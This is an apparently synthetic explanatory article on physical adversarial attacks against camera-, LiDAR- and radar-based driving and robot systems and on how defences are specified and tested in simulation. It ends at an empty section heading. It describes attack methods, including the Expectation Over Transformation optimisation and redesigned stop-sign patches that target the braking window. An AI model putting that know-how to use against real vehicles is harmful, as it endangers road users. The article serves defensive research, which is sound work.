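# Defending Robots and Vehicles Against Physical Adversarial Attacks, and Testing the Defences in Simulation

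## How a change in the scene can mislead a machine

A physical perturbation is a deliberate change to a scene, or to a sensor's physical input, that someone makes to cause an error in an AI system without access to its software. Stickers on a stop sign can be physical perturbations, as can a laser aimed at a car's distance sensor. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region of the scene, that an attacker has optimised to mislead a vision model. Physical perturbations matter most for machines that move, because a labelling error that would do little harm in a stored photograph can make a car drive through a junction where it should stop.

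The research began with digital images, and for some years it was unclear whether the attacks would work against vehicles on the road. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the work on autonomous driving, cites a 2017 paper whose title said there was no need to worry about such attacks on object detection in vehicles. Two papers in 2018 then demonstrated physical attacks on camera-based detectors. Of the 53 papers in the survey, 48 presented new attacks and only 8 presented effective new defences.

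### From a camera image to a movement

As a car approaches a junction with a stop sign, its camera delivers many images a second, each a grid of numbers. In the modular design that Shen and colleagues describe, each image goes first to perception, where an object detector draws a box around the sign and attaches a label and a confidence score. A tracker links that box to the boxes from earlier images, so that the software can keep a continuous record of the sign even if the detector misses it in a few images. Localisation determines where the car is, and prediction estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. Planning uses all this to produce a trajectory, which here ends at the stop line, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

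Other designs replace several of these modules with one neural network. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) examined driving programs from a public competition in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In many of them, a network takes in the camera image and outputs waypoints, which are points on the road ahead that the car should pass through. Ordinary code still computes the steering and throttle from these waypoints, using a PID controller, a simple feedback rule that corrects for the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Two of the three programs they attacked also check the waypoints using satellite positioning. If the waypoints lead too far from the next point on the planned route, the car steers for the route point instead.

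Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that industry mostly used modular designs in commercial vehicles, because engineers can debug them and write safety rules into them. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri that covers work up to May 2025, describes a trend towards end-to-end systems, in which the camera image may directly determine what a vehicle or robot does.

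A robot arm goes through much the same steps as a vehicle, but over a shorter distance. To put a cup on a tray, a modular arm uses perception to locate the cup and estimate its orientation, a planner to choose a grip and a path for the hand, and a controller to drive the motors in the joints. Tracking and prediction matter less over a still table than on a road, but they matter again as soon as a person reaches in. A vision-language-action model (VLA) replaces most of these steps by turning camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements, typically a small displacement of the hand and a command to open or close the gripper.

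The actions of both the car and the arm change the next image. When the car brakes, the sign grows more slowly in the frame, and when the car drifts left, the whole scene shifts right. A camera on the arm's wrist moves with the hand. If the hand arrives two centimetres off, it may knock the cup over and leave the model with a scene that nobody planned for. An error can therefore grow or correct itself a moment later.

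### Why an optimised pattern works

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple explanation of how small changes to the inputs can mislead a neural network. A unit in the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each input with a positive weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and lower each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then increases the sum. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the sum rises by $\epsilon m n$, so the total change grows with the number of inputs even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$.

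A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 150,528 values. If $\epsilon$ is 0.007 and the average weight is 0.01, altering one value moves the sum by 0.00007, and altering all of them moves it by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the sum, because its contributions cancel. For a deep network, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error. Developers use the same calculation to train the network.

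This works very well as a recipe for attacks but less well as an explanation of them. It assumes that the network behaves almost linearly around a given image, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the network was markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed the attacks to the data instead. Images contain patterns that predict the right label well but are brittle and mean nothing to a person, and a model trained only for accuracy uses them. This explanation is also incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that exploit such patterns from attacks that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

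More recent work examines how features overlap inside a network. Models represent more features than they have dimensions to keep apart, which researchers call superposition, so changing one feature also changes others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from this overlap. A standard search found attacks that closely matched the calculated ones (cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). The share of attacks on one network that also worked on another, separately trained network rose from 5% to 98% as the overlap in the two networks became more alike. They regard superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability to these attacks.

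Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this with the brittle patterns of Ilyas and colleagues. In a toy model with 100 features, training on attacked inputs made the network discard exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had made weak in advance. But a toy model that reconstructs its own input is very different from a traffic-sign detector. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they concede that the field has no widely accepted explanation.

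Attacks that transfer between models are the practical worry for defenders, because an attacker who cannot obtain the model in a particular car may still succeed with a pattern optimised on a similar model.

### From pixels to paper

A digital attacker edits the pixel values in an image and knows that exactly those values will reach the model. Someone who prints a patch has no such control, because the printer shifts the colours, sunlight bleaches them, and the camera adds blur and noise. As the car approaches, the patch grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame, and its angle keeps changing. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) adds to this list differences between cameras, objects that hide part of the patch, and creases in the patch. One fixed pattern has to work under all these conditions. However, a physical attacker often doesn't need to disguise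 the patch. Wong and colleagues place no limit on how conspicuous their patch may be, because they assume that no human is supervising the drive.

Early digital patterns failed this test. They often lost their effect after a minor rotation or a change of light, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) notes that some researchers had concluded from such failures that physical attacks were not feasible. The answer came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, under the name Expectation Over Transformation. Instead of optimising the pattern for one image, the attacker optimises its average effect over many simulated viewing conditions:

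$$\min_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the altered pattern and $T$ is the range of conditions the attacker expects. Each $t$ is one such condition, for example a particular combination of distance, angle and brightness, and $t(x')$ is the image the model receives under that condition. $P$ is the probability the model gives to the label the attacker wants. The term in brackets is the loss, which is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over conditions. The computer draws a few conditions, adjusts the pattern slightly to lower the loss, then repeats with new conditions. Athalye and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the visible change small.

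They tested the method on a 3D-printed turtle, with a surface pattern optimised to make an image classifier label it a rifle. To prepare for the real object, they included camera noise, lighting and the 3D printer's colour errors in the simulation. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle 82 times, gave another wrong label 16 times and was right twice. A baseball with "espresso" as its target label received that label in 59 of 100 photographs. Making the attack robust to a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the object.

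The classifier, Inception v3, is long obsolete, but the method is still used. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), Eykholt and colleagues, whose altered stop signs became the standard example in this field, also simulated different distances, angles and lighting. Wong and colleagues had each program drive through the chosen spot several times in the simulator, collected the camera images and optimised one patch over all of them.

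### What an attacker can change

A patch changes the surface of an object. Other attacks change an object's shape or its place in the scene, or act on the sensor without changing the scene. The examples below all come from the survey by Shen and colleagues. Several involve LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

| What the attacker changes | Example | Intended error |
|---|---|---|
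| Object texture | A poster covers a stop sign | The camera-based detector misses the sign |
| Object shape | A traffic cone has a specially computed shape | Camera and LiDAR both fail to reveal the cone |
| Object position | A drone holds a board at a chosen point in the air | The LiDAR-based detector misses the vehicle in front |
| Light into a camera | A beam produces lens flare | The detector misreads the image |
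| Laser into a LiDAR | Laser pulses add false points to the distance measurements | The car registers an obstacle on an empty road |
| Sound | A tone disturbs the motion sensor that stabilises the camera | The image blurs and the detector errs |
| Radio | A transmitter sends false radar signals | The radar reports an object that is not there |

Names for these groups vary. Shen and colleagues call the first three rows physical-world attacks and the others sensor attacks, while *AD$^2$* (2026) uses "physics-based" for attacks that exploit the hardware through sound or electromagnetic interference. All of these attacks are physical perturbations, unlike malware and tampered training data, which require access to the software or to its development.

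Research has focused heavily on object texture, which was altered in half of the attacks that Shen and colleagues counted. They suggest this is probably because a printed pattern is the most direct physical version of a digital one. Texture has since gained another use, because a robot whose model can read may treat printed words as a command.

### Two gaps between a misled model and an accident

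Shen and colleagues argue that two gaps separate an attack on a vision model from an attack on a vehicle.

The system-to-AI gap lies between the physical change and the model's input. It is fairly easy to find a set of pixel values that misleads a detector, but harder to find stickers that will produce those values after light, lens and sensor have had their effect. Some sets of pixel values correspond to no object that anyone could build. Optimising over viewing conditions is one way to bridge this gap.

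The AI-to-system gap is the difference between a model making an error and the machine behaving wrongly as a result. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign at 80 metres but detects it at 40. At 30 miles per hour the car still has enough room to stop, so the error does no harm. A tracker may also retain the sign through the images in which the detector misses it, or a rule may override the network's output. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that attacks that hide an object in more than 70% of detections can leave the driving unchanged.

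Lopez Pellicer and colleagues argue instead that, in a tightly coupled system, an error in perception can pass into planning and control and be amplified on the way. The two positions are compatible, because whether an error fades or grows depends on what lies downstream of the model. A designer cannot tell which will happen from the model alone. This is the reason for distinguishing a component-level result, such as the share of images in which a detector misses a sign, from a system-level result, such as the number of times the car crosses the stop line.

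### Open loop, closed loop and the move to simulation

An open-loop test runs the software on fixed images or recordings. Testers can paste a patch into a recorded drive and count how often the detector fails, and they can test thousands of images in minutes. But the recording does not change in response to the software's decisions. If the patch makes the software turn the steering by two degrees, the next image still shows the car in the middle of its lane.

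In a closed-loop test, the machine's actions change what its sensors receive next. A car travelling at 15 metres per second with its heading off by two degrees moves about half a metre sideways in one second. The patch then appears at a new angle and may stop working, the off-centre lane markings may prompt a correction, or the car may keep drifting. Only a closed-loop test can show which of these happens. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which the driving model plans a trajectory from a generated image, a traffic simulator moves the car along it, and the next image is generated from the new traffic situation.

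Driving a real car on a test track also closes the loop, with better fidelity than any simulator. But Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 per vehicle, not counting the track and engineering time, and a successful attack is dangerous by design. They found that only about a quarter of the studies they surveyed included any system-level test.

Simulation removes the danger and most of the cost, and it makes conditions repeatable. Shen and colleagues combined five speeds, three kinds of light and three kinds of weather into 45 scenarios for their stop-sign study. Running the same scenarios on a real road would mean waiting for several rainy sunrises. Wong and colleagues add that results from a course on one university campus, with one custom-built car, are hard for other groups to reproduce, whereas anyone can download CARLA and the competition programs. However, a simulator cannot test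 a printed patch under real light. CARLA's daylight bleaches a patch's colours in its own way, so Wong and colleagues had to adjust their patches to the simulator's lighting before testing them there.

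## Specifying the attacker, the hazard and the pass criterion

Before choosing a defence, a designer needs to write down who might attack the machine, where it operates, which harm the defence must prevent and how much the defence may cost. Otherwise two teams can test the same defence and reach opposite conclusions because only one team assumed the attacker had a copy of the detector.

A specification for one hazard can be short. The example below is for a car that must stop at stop signs, and its numbers are illustrative.

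| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Has a copy of the detector and knows how the defence works |
| Attacker's access | Can stick printed material on a sign, but cannot touch the car or its software |
| Operating conditions | Urban roads, 10 to 35 mph, daylight, dry or rainy |
| Harm | The car crosses the stop line without stopping |
| Pass criterion | Under attack, the car crosses the line in fewer than 1% of approaches at every speed |
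| Clean performance | Without an attack, the defended car misses no more stops than the undefended car and makes at most one needless stop per 1,000 km |
| Delay | The defence adds at most 20 milliseconds per image |
| Computing cost | The defence runs on the car's existing computer |

### What the attacker knows, can touch and can place

Shen and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the AI system, including the model's weights and sensor settings. A gray-box attacker lacks some of this, usually the weights, but may still see the model's confidence scores. A black-box attacker has no access to anything inside the vehicle and may have to optimise a pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the target. About two thirds of the attacks in their survey assumed white-box knowledge, 24% gray-box and 9% black-box.

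White-box access is a sensible assumption for a test, even though a criminal using a printed attack would often lack it, because a defence that holds against an attacker with the model's weights should also hold against one without them. The specification needs to state separately whether the attacker knows about the defence, since an attacker may have the detector's weights without knowing that its input is filtered first.

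The attacker's access determines which attacks belong in the test. Someone who can reach only the roadside can alter a sign or a billboard, while putting a translucent film on the camera lens requires brief, unobserved access to the car. The specification should also limit the size, number and movement of the objects that the attacker places. Some defences come with a proof that covers only small patches. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues cite PatchCleanser, whose guarantee covers patches of up to 2% of the image. A patch of fixed physical size fills more of the image as the car approaches, so the tester has to convert a limit in square centimetres to pixels at each distance.

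### Where the machine operates and what must not happen

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, divide the context of an attack into three parts: the rest of the driving software, from tracking to control; the vehicle itself, including how hard it can brake and where its camera sits; and the driving scenario, which includes the speed limit, the lane width, the position of the sign beside the lane and the event that counts as a failure. If a specification omits any of these, the result is undetermined.

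Shen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of harm: safety hazards, such as a collision with an undetected vehicle; violations of traffic rules; and loss of mobility, such as when a car stands still in front of an obstacle that does not exist. A defence that reduces one harm can increase another. If the car stops whenever an image looks suspicious, it will run fewer stop signs, but an attacker can then block a road with just a suspicious-looking poster. A designer who cares about both outcomes has to set a limit for each.

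The survey found that 96% of attacks aimed to make the AI system's output wrong, and none tried to delay the output or shut it off. A designer who considers delay a realistic threat will therefore find few existing attacks to test with.

### What a defence may cost

Shen and colleagues use five criteria to judge whether a defence is deployable. The defence should add negligible delay, need negligible extra computing, and require no model training, additional dataset or hardware changes. Of the eight defence papers in their survey, seven met the hardware criterion, four the delay criterion, three the dataset criterion, two the training criterion and two the computing criterion. One defence could not keep up with the frame rate of the camera and LiDAR.

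The developer trains the defence once, but the delay recurs on every image the car processes. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres per second, so a defence that adds 100 milliseconds before the brakes respond lengthens the stopping distance by 1.3 metres. It is better to specify the delay in milliseconds than to call it "negligible".

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose a score for comparing defences, the Autonomous Systems Adversarial Defense Score (AS-ADS). It has four axes: real-time capability, adaptability to new attacks without complete retraining, interpretability for human operators, and efficient use of computing power and energy. They applied it to 30 defences, half of them from general computer vision and half designed for autonomous systems. They also rated whole families of defences on the same four axes:

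| Family | What it does | Real-time | Adaptability | Interpretability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked images | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Input pre-processing | Cleans or alters the image before the model receives it | High | Low | Moderate | High |
| Model ensembles | Combines the outputs of several models | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
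| Detection | Raises an alarm about suspicious inputs | High | Moderate | High | Moderate |
| Certified defences | Proves that no attack within a stated limit can change the output | Moderate | Low | High | Moderate |
| Unified frameworks | Combines several of these methods | High | High | High | Moderate |

The table is useful for drawing up a shortlist, but the ratings are coarse. Input pre-processing, for instance, includes both simple resizing and purification with a diffusion model, which runs a generative network over the image in many steps. The two are very unlikely to need the same amount of computation on a car's computer. The efficiency rating for adversarial training reflects its training and memory requirements, although the finished model runs in real time.

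More importantly, neither list covers whether the defence prevents the harm, or how well the defended machine works when nobody is attacking it (its clean performance). For example, a defence could make the car stop at every junction, whether or not there is a sign. It would need no training, data or hardware, add no delay, work against any attack that hides a stop sign, and be easy for an operator to understand. It would satisfy all five criteria and do well on all four axes, but the car would drive too badly for anyone to want to use it. Deployability scores should therefore supplement the pass criterion, not replace it.

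### The metrics

Most published results on stop signs use some of the following measures. In the first three rows, a "miss" is a frame (one camera image) in which the detector fails to find the sign.

| Metric | Definition | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Frame-wise attack success | Share of frames within a stated distance that are misses | Component |
| Best success in $n$ consecutive frames | Highest share of misses in any stretch of $n$ frames | Component |
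| Longest run of missed frames | Largest number of misses with no detection in between | Component |
| Stopping rate | Share of runs in which the car stops, even if it stops beyond the line | System |
| Violation rate | Share of runs in which the car crosses the stop line | System |
| Violation distance | How far beyond the line the car stops, or infinity if it never stops | System |
| Collision rate | Share of runs in which the car hits a person or object | System |
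| CARLA driving score | Route completion multiplied by an infraction penalty | System |

Frame-wise success does not depend on the order of the misses. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 90 out of 100 frames. If it finds the sign in every tenth frame, the longest run of misses is 9. If it finds the sign in the first ten frames and never again, the longest run is 90. Frame-wise success is 90% in both cases, but the effects on the car can be very different.

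Stopping rate and violation rate also need to appear together, because a car that always stops two metres too late has a rate of 100% for both.

The driving score comes from the public competition in the CARLA simulator:

$$\text{driving score} = R \times P$$

Here $R$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes, and $P$ is a penalty factor that equals 1 for a drive without infractions and falls with each infraction. *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) gives the factor for running a stop sign as 0.8, a mild penalty compared with many others. A car that completes its route but runs one stop sign therefore scores $100 \times 0.8 = 80$, the same as a car that obeys every rule but gets stuck after 80% of the route. The score is convenient for ranking driving programs, but it would be a poor pass criterion for a stop-sign defence because it doesn't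 show whether the car ran the stop sign.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for a driving program that stops fully at stop signs and drives on where there are none, and found only one among the 27 they examined. They suspect that the others learned to give stop signs a low priority because the penalty for ignoring them is so mild. Such a program would commit violations in an attack test even if the sign were clean.

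### Three attacks on a stop sign

Shen and colleagues used these metrics in a 2022 case study on PASS, their simulation platform for testing attacks and defences on whole driving systems. They chose stop signs because these were the most common target in this field, yet none of the stop-sign papers in the survey had measured what the car did.

The simulated car drove along a straight urban road towards an intersection with an altered sign. Shen and colleagues built three versions of its modular software, which processed 20 images per second. One took the distance to the sign from a map, another estimated it from the sign's apparent size, and the third combined the detector's output with the sign's entry in the map. The 45 scenarios combined five speeds, from 10 to 30 mph in steps of 5, with light at sunrise, noon or sunset and with sunny, cloudy or rainy weather. Shen and colleagues averaged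 their results over ten runs of each configuration.

All three attacks aimed to hide the sign. Shen and colleagues ran ShapeShifter's original code and misled the detector at 12 of 15 test positions, compared with 11 of 15 in the original paper. They rebuilt Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), the attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and the detector missed the sign in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5% in the original. They could not reproduce the third attack, Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), at its published strength, so they made the detector fail at the rates the original paper reports for each distance and angle. As a result, light and weather did not affect that part of the study.

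| Attack | Detector | Best success in 50 consecutive frames | Stop-line violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter | Faster R-CNN | At least 97% at every speed | At 10 mph only |
| RP2 | YOLOv2 | 100% at 10 mph, about 50% to 91% at higher speeds | None |
| SIB (modelled) | YOLOv3 | 100% at 10 mph, 47% at 15 mph, at least 97% from 20 mph | None |

ShapeShifter fooled the detector almost every time at every speed, but it caused violations only at 10 mph. At that speed, the car never stopped with two of the three software versions, and the third had no violations. From 15 to 30 mph, which Shen and colleagues consider more typical of roads with stop signs, the car stopped before the line in every run, whatever the light or weather.

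The results also show why a pass criterion should apply at every speed. In the two vulnerable versions, ShapeShifter's violation rate averages 20% over the five speeds, but the rate at each individual speed is different from 20%.

### The tracker and the braking distance

Shen and colleagues attribute the low violation rates mainly to the tracker. In their software, the tracker creates a record of the sign, called a track, after the detector finds the sign in four frames. It deletes the track only after the detector misses the sign in 40 consecutive frames, which takes two seconds at 20 frames per second. While the track exists, the planner treats the sign as present and starts braking when the car reaches its braking distance. If the tracker deletes the track before the car stops, the planner accelerates again.

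The braking distance $d$ follows from the speed $v$ and the deceleration $a$:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Shen and colleagues set $a$ to 3.4 m/s², a comfortable braking rate. At 10 mph, or 4.47 m/s, the car needs $4.47^2 / 6.8 \approx 2.9$ metres to stop. At 30 mph, or 13.4 m/s, it needs about 26 metres, nine times the distance at three times the speed.

An attacker who wants the track to disappear before braking begins must make the detector miss the sign continuously for two seconds. At 10 mph the car travels 8.9 metres in that time, so the misses must last from about 12 metres to about 3 metres from the sign. At 30 mph they must last from about 53 metres to 26 metres. ShapeShifter achieved miss rates of 91% to 100% within 10 metres but only 60% to 74% within 30 metres. At 10 mph, most of the required distance falls within 10 metres of the sign, but at 30 mph the car starts braking before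 it gets that close.

A long run of misses may therefore do no harm, depending on when it occurs. If it comes while the sign is far away, the detector may find the sign again in time and the tracker will create a new track. If it starts late in the braking phase, the car may stop before the fortieth miss. This probably explains how a detector could miss 50 frames in a row in some simulated approaches without causing a violation.

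The length of the run is also hard to predict from frame-wise success. Suppose the detector misses each frame with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance of 50 misses in a row is then

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005,$$

or 0.5%. For the 40 misses that delete a track it is 1.5%. These figures apply to one particular stretch of frames. In an approach of 80 frames the run can begin at 41 different points, which raises the chance of at least one run of 40 to about 7%. Most approaches would still keep the track, despite an attack that sounds overwhelming at the component level.

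But real frames are not independent. The car moves less than a metre between consecutive frames, so the sign has almost the same size, angle and lighting in both. If a pattern misleads the detector in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Suppose the probability of a miss after a miss is 99%, while the overall share of misses remains 90%. The chance that a given stretch of 40 consecutive frames are all misses is then $0.9 \times 0.99^{39}$, or about 61%, compared with 1.5% for independent frames. For 50 frames it is about 55%. The frame-wise success rate is 90% in both cases, so a test report also needs to give the length and position of the runs of misses.

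### Measured detection rates and an attack on the whole system

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with more realistic input, using detection rates measured outdoors instead of simulated light. They printed full-size altered signs, set them up beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They divided this range into nine bands, ran each detector on at least 400 frames per band and calculated how often it missed the sign. In the simulator, they started with correct detections of the sign and randomly deleted them at the miss rate for each band. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of a band's frames, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections there.

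RP2, SIB and a 2022 attack known as FTE caused no violations in tests against four detectors. The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. When SIB was used against YOLOv3, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop from 30 mph, and the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from the sign.

RP2's component-level success averaged 71.2%, the highest of the five pairings. But YOLOv2 never found even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, so five of the nine distance bands in that average don't measure the pattern's effect. Between 10 and 15 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one (76.2% against 71.3%). In the range that Wang and colleagues consider critical, RP2's success was only 33.1%. A component-level test should always include the clean sign at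 the same distances.

The random deletion also treats frames within a band as independent. Runs of misses may well have been longer in the original videos than in the simulation, so the method probably understates the violation rate. The study is also not fully independent of the earlier one. The two teams share several members, and Wang, Luo and colleagues name PASS as the source of the driving software in *Poster*, a conference summary of the same work.

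Wang and colleagues then asked whether the attacks were inherently harmless or just poorly optimised. Earlier attackers had given equal weight to every size at which a sign might appear in the image. However, a car at constant speed records more frames in which the sign is distant and small than frames in which it is close and large, and the number of frames at an apparent size $s$ is proportional to $1/s^2$. Earlier attackers had also chosen the range of sizes without considering the car's braking distance. Once the car is within that distance of the sign, it cannot stop in time even if it detects the sign, and beyond the detector's normal range it would miss the sign even without an attack. Wang and colleagues weighted the sizes by how often they occur and optimised only for those seen between these two distances.

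| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The 10% in the fourth row required an additional adjustment to the pattern. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average, but overall component-level success rose far less (from 41.0% to 62.3% for FTE on YOLOv5), because most of the gain came at the distances that mattered. The result on PASS was therefore reassuring partly because the attackers had not considered the tracker and the brakes. A defender who tests only with those attackers' patterns may credit the defence when the attack failed because it was poorly targeted.

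The zeros also understate the harm the original attacks can do. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the tracker and the brakes for FTE on YOLOv5 at 35 mph. With braking at 6.0 m/s², the original attack caused no violations under any of three tracker settings. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings from Baidu's Apollo software, and in 50% with those from Autoware, another driving system. Part of this effect may come from the detector's limited range, because gentle braking has to start at about 36 metres, where YOLOv5 found even a clean sign in only a quarter of frames. Either way, violation rates cannot be compared unless the specification states the deceleration.

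In the pedestrian tests, by contrast, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs even with an existing T-shirt patch, designed to hide the wearer from a detector. With the redesigned patch, it hit the pedestrian in 82%. Wang and colleagues do not report a collision rate for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of these collisions the patches caused. Still, a designer should not assume that trackers will protect pedestrians just because they protected the car from some stop-sign attacks.

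### Patterned shirts and a needless stop

The detectors in these studies are several generations old. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues tested a newer design, Simlingo, the only one of the 27 programs that obeyed stop signs. In Simlingo, a language model interprets the camera image before the program steers the car. The researchers examined the opposite harm, a car that stops where there is no sign.

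The researchers removed the stop sign from an intersection in CARLA and instead put pedestrians on the pavement, wearing shirts with a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and general shape. For the attack, they altered the flower so that a detector would report a stop sign. They optimised this pattern on YOLOv5, without access to Simlingo's internal model. For comparison, they also tested the unaltered flower and plain shirts, with ten runs per condition. A run counted as a successful attack only if the car stopped completely and the program reported a stop sign at that moment.

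A single pedestrian never caused such a stop, either standing or walking. Two pedestrians standing still, each with half of the picture, did not cause one either. When the pair walked alongside the car, the halves stayed in view for longer and the results changed:

| Shirts on two walking pedestrians | Full stops in 10 runs | Stop-sign reports per pedestrian report |
|---|---|---|
| Altered flower | 5 | 13.9 |
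| Unaltered flower | 3 | 25.6 |
| Plain | 1 | 2.8 |

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues conclude that an error has to persist over time to affect the car, which agrees with the tracker's arithmetic. The evidence for the optimised pattern itself is much weaker. With ten runs each, a difference of five stops against three could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.65), and even five against one gives p ≈ 0.14.

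The component-level figures also disagree. On YOLOv5, the altered flower produced a stop-sign detection in 33% of test images and the unaltered flower in 0.7%, which suggests that the optimisation caused the false detections. In Simlingo's reports, however, the ratio of stop signs to pedestrians was higher for the unaltered flower. This ratio is unreliable because it also rises when the program reports fewer pedestrians. With nobody in the scene it was 15, higher than for the attack, since the program tends to report stop signs near intersections anyway.

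The unaltered flower and the plain shirts are the most useful part of the design for someone writing a specification. If the harm is defined as "the car stops for an optimised pattern", a defence that recognises such patterns might pass. But that defence would probably not prevent the three stops caused by an ordinary picture of a flower, which also count as harm if the definition is "the car stops where there is no sign".

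## Defences inside the perception model

Many defences try to prevent the perception model from making the error. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues classify 115 of the 237 papers in their review as work on defences. Shen and colleagues found a far smaller share in 2022, but the newer review has looser criteria for what counts as defence work and also covers general computer vision. A developer has four main options: train the model on attacked images, clean every image before the model receives it, find and mask the patch, or arrange the computation so that a patch of limited size provably cannot change the output.

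### A distance model and a stop-sign detector

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested training and cleaning on two models. One is Supercombo, the neural network in Comma.ai's driver-assistance system, OpenPilot. Supercombo uses camera images to predict the distance to the car ahead, among other things. The other is YOLOv8, an object detector that the researchers configured to find only stop signs.

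For the distance model, the researchers altered the pixels on the car ahead in every frame of recorded drives. The simplest alteration was random noise. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step along the gradient, and Auto-PGD takes many steps and adapts their size. CAP-Attack adjusts its pattern from frame to frame. For the stop signs, the researchers replaced CAP-Attack with RP2, the sign-altering attack described in the previous section.

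Auto-PGD had the largest effect on the undefended distance model, which placed the car ahead an average of 34.45 metres too far away when it was within 20 metres. The average error was 29.62 metres for CAP-Attack, 18.34 for FGSM and 0.30 for random noise. Beyond 20 metres, even Auto-PGD caused an average error of only 8 to 9 metres, probably because a distant car fills fewer pixels.

These errors are differences from the model's own prediction for the unaltered frame, not from a measured distance. The researchers also edited the recordings digitally, with more precision than any printed patch could achieve. The results are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating the danger on the road.

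### Adversarial training

The usual objective of adversarial training is

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta_i \in S} \; L\big(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$x_i$ is one of $N$ training images, $y_i$ is its correct label and $w$ stands for the weights of the model $f_w$. The inner maximisation searches the set $S$ of permitted changes for the one, $\delta_i$, that gives the largest loss $L$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. In practice, training alternates between attacking a batch of images using the current weights and updating the weights on the attacked batch. To train against patches, the developer lets $S$ contain any change within one region, instead of only changes that are small everywhere. *PBCAT* (2025) applies this kind of training to object detectors.

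If each attack takes ten gradient steps, adversarial training needs about eleven passes through the network per training step instead of one, but the finished model runs as fast as before. The method relies on the training attacks resembling those on the road, and it can reduce performance on clean inputs.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler version and retrained their models on fixed sets of attacked images. Their results show that this training can transfer badly to other perturbations. After training on RP2 images, YOLOv8 found fewer signs under random noise than before retraining (54.5% instead of 63.1%). Under FGSM it found about as many as before, but its average precision (AP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes, dropped from 72.7% to 40.8%.

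Training on a mixture of all four attacks worked better. It cut the distance model's close-range error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But the model underestimated distances between 60 and 80 metres by 43.04 metres under random noise, the weakest of the four attacks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training improved robustness at close range but reduced it at long range. That explanation doesn't fit the other results well, because the model's average error at the same long range was below 1.5 metres under the three stronger attacks. The measurement should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

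Attackers can also optimise new patterns against a retrained model. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) simulates this with the detector YOLOv10, alternating between optimising patches and retraining the detector on them. Detectors from later rounds were more robust, but against patches from a still later round they recovered only part of their clean performance.

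### Cleaning the image

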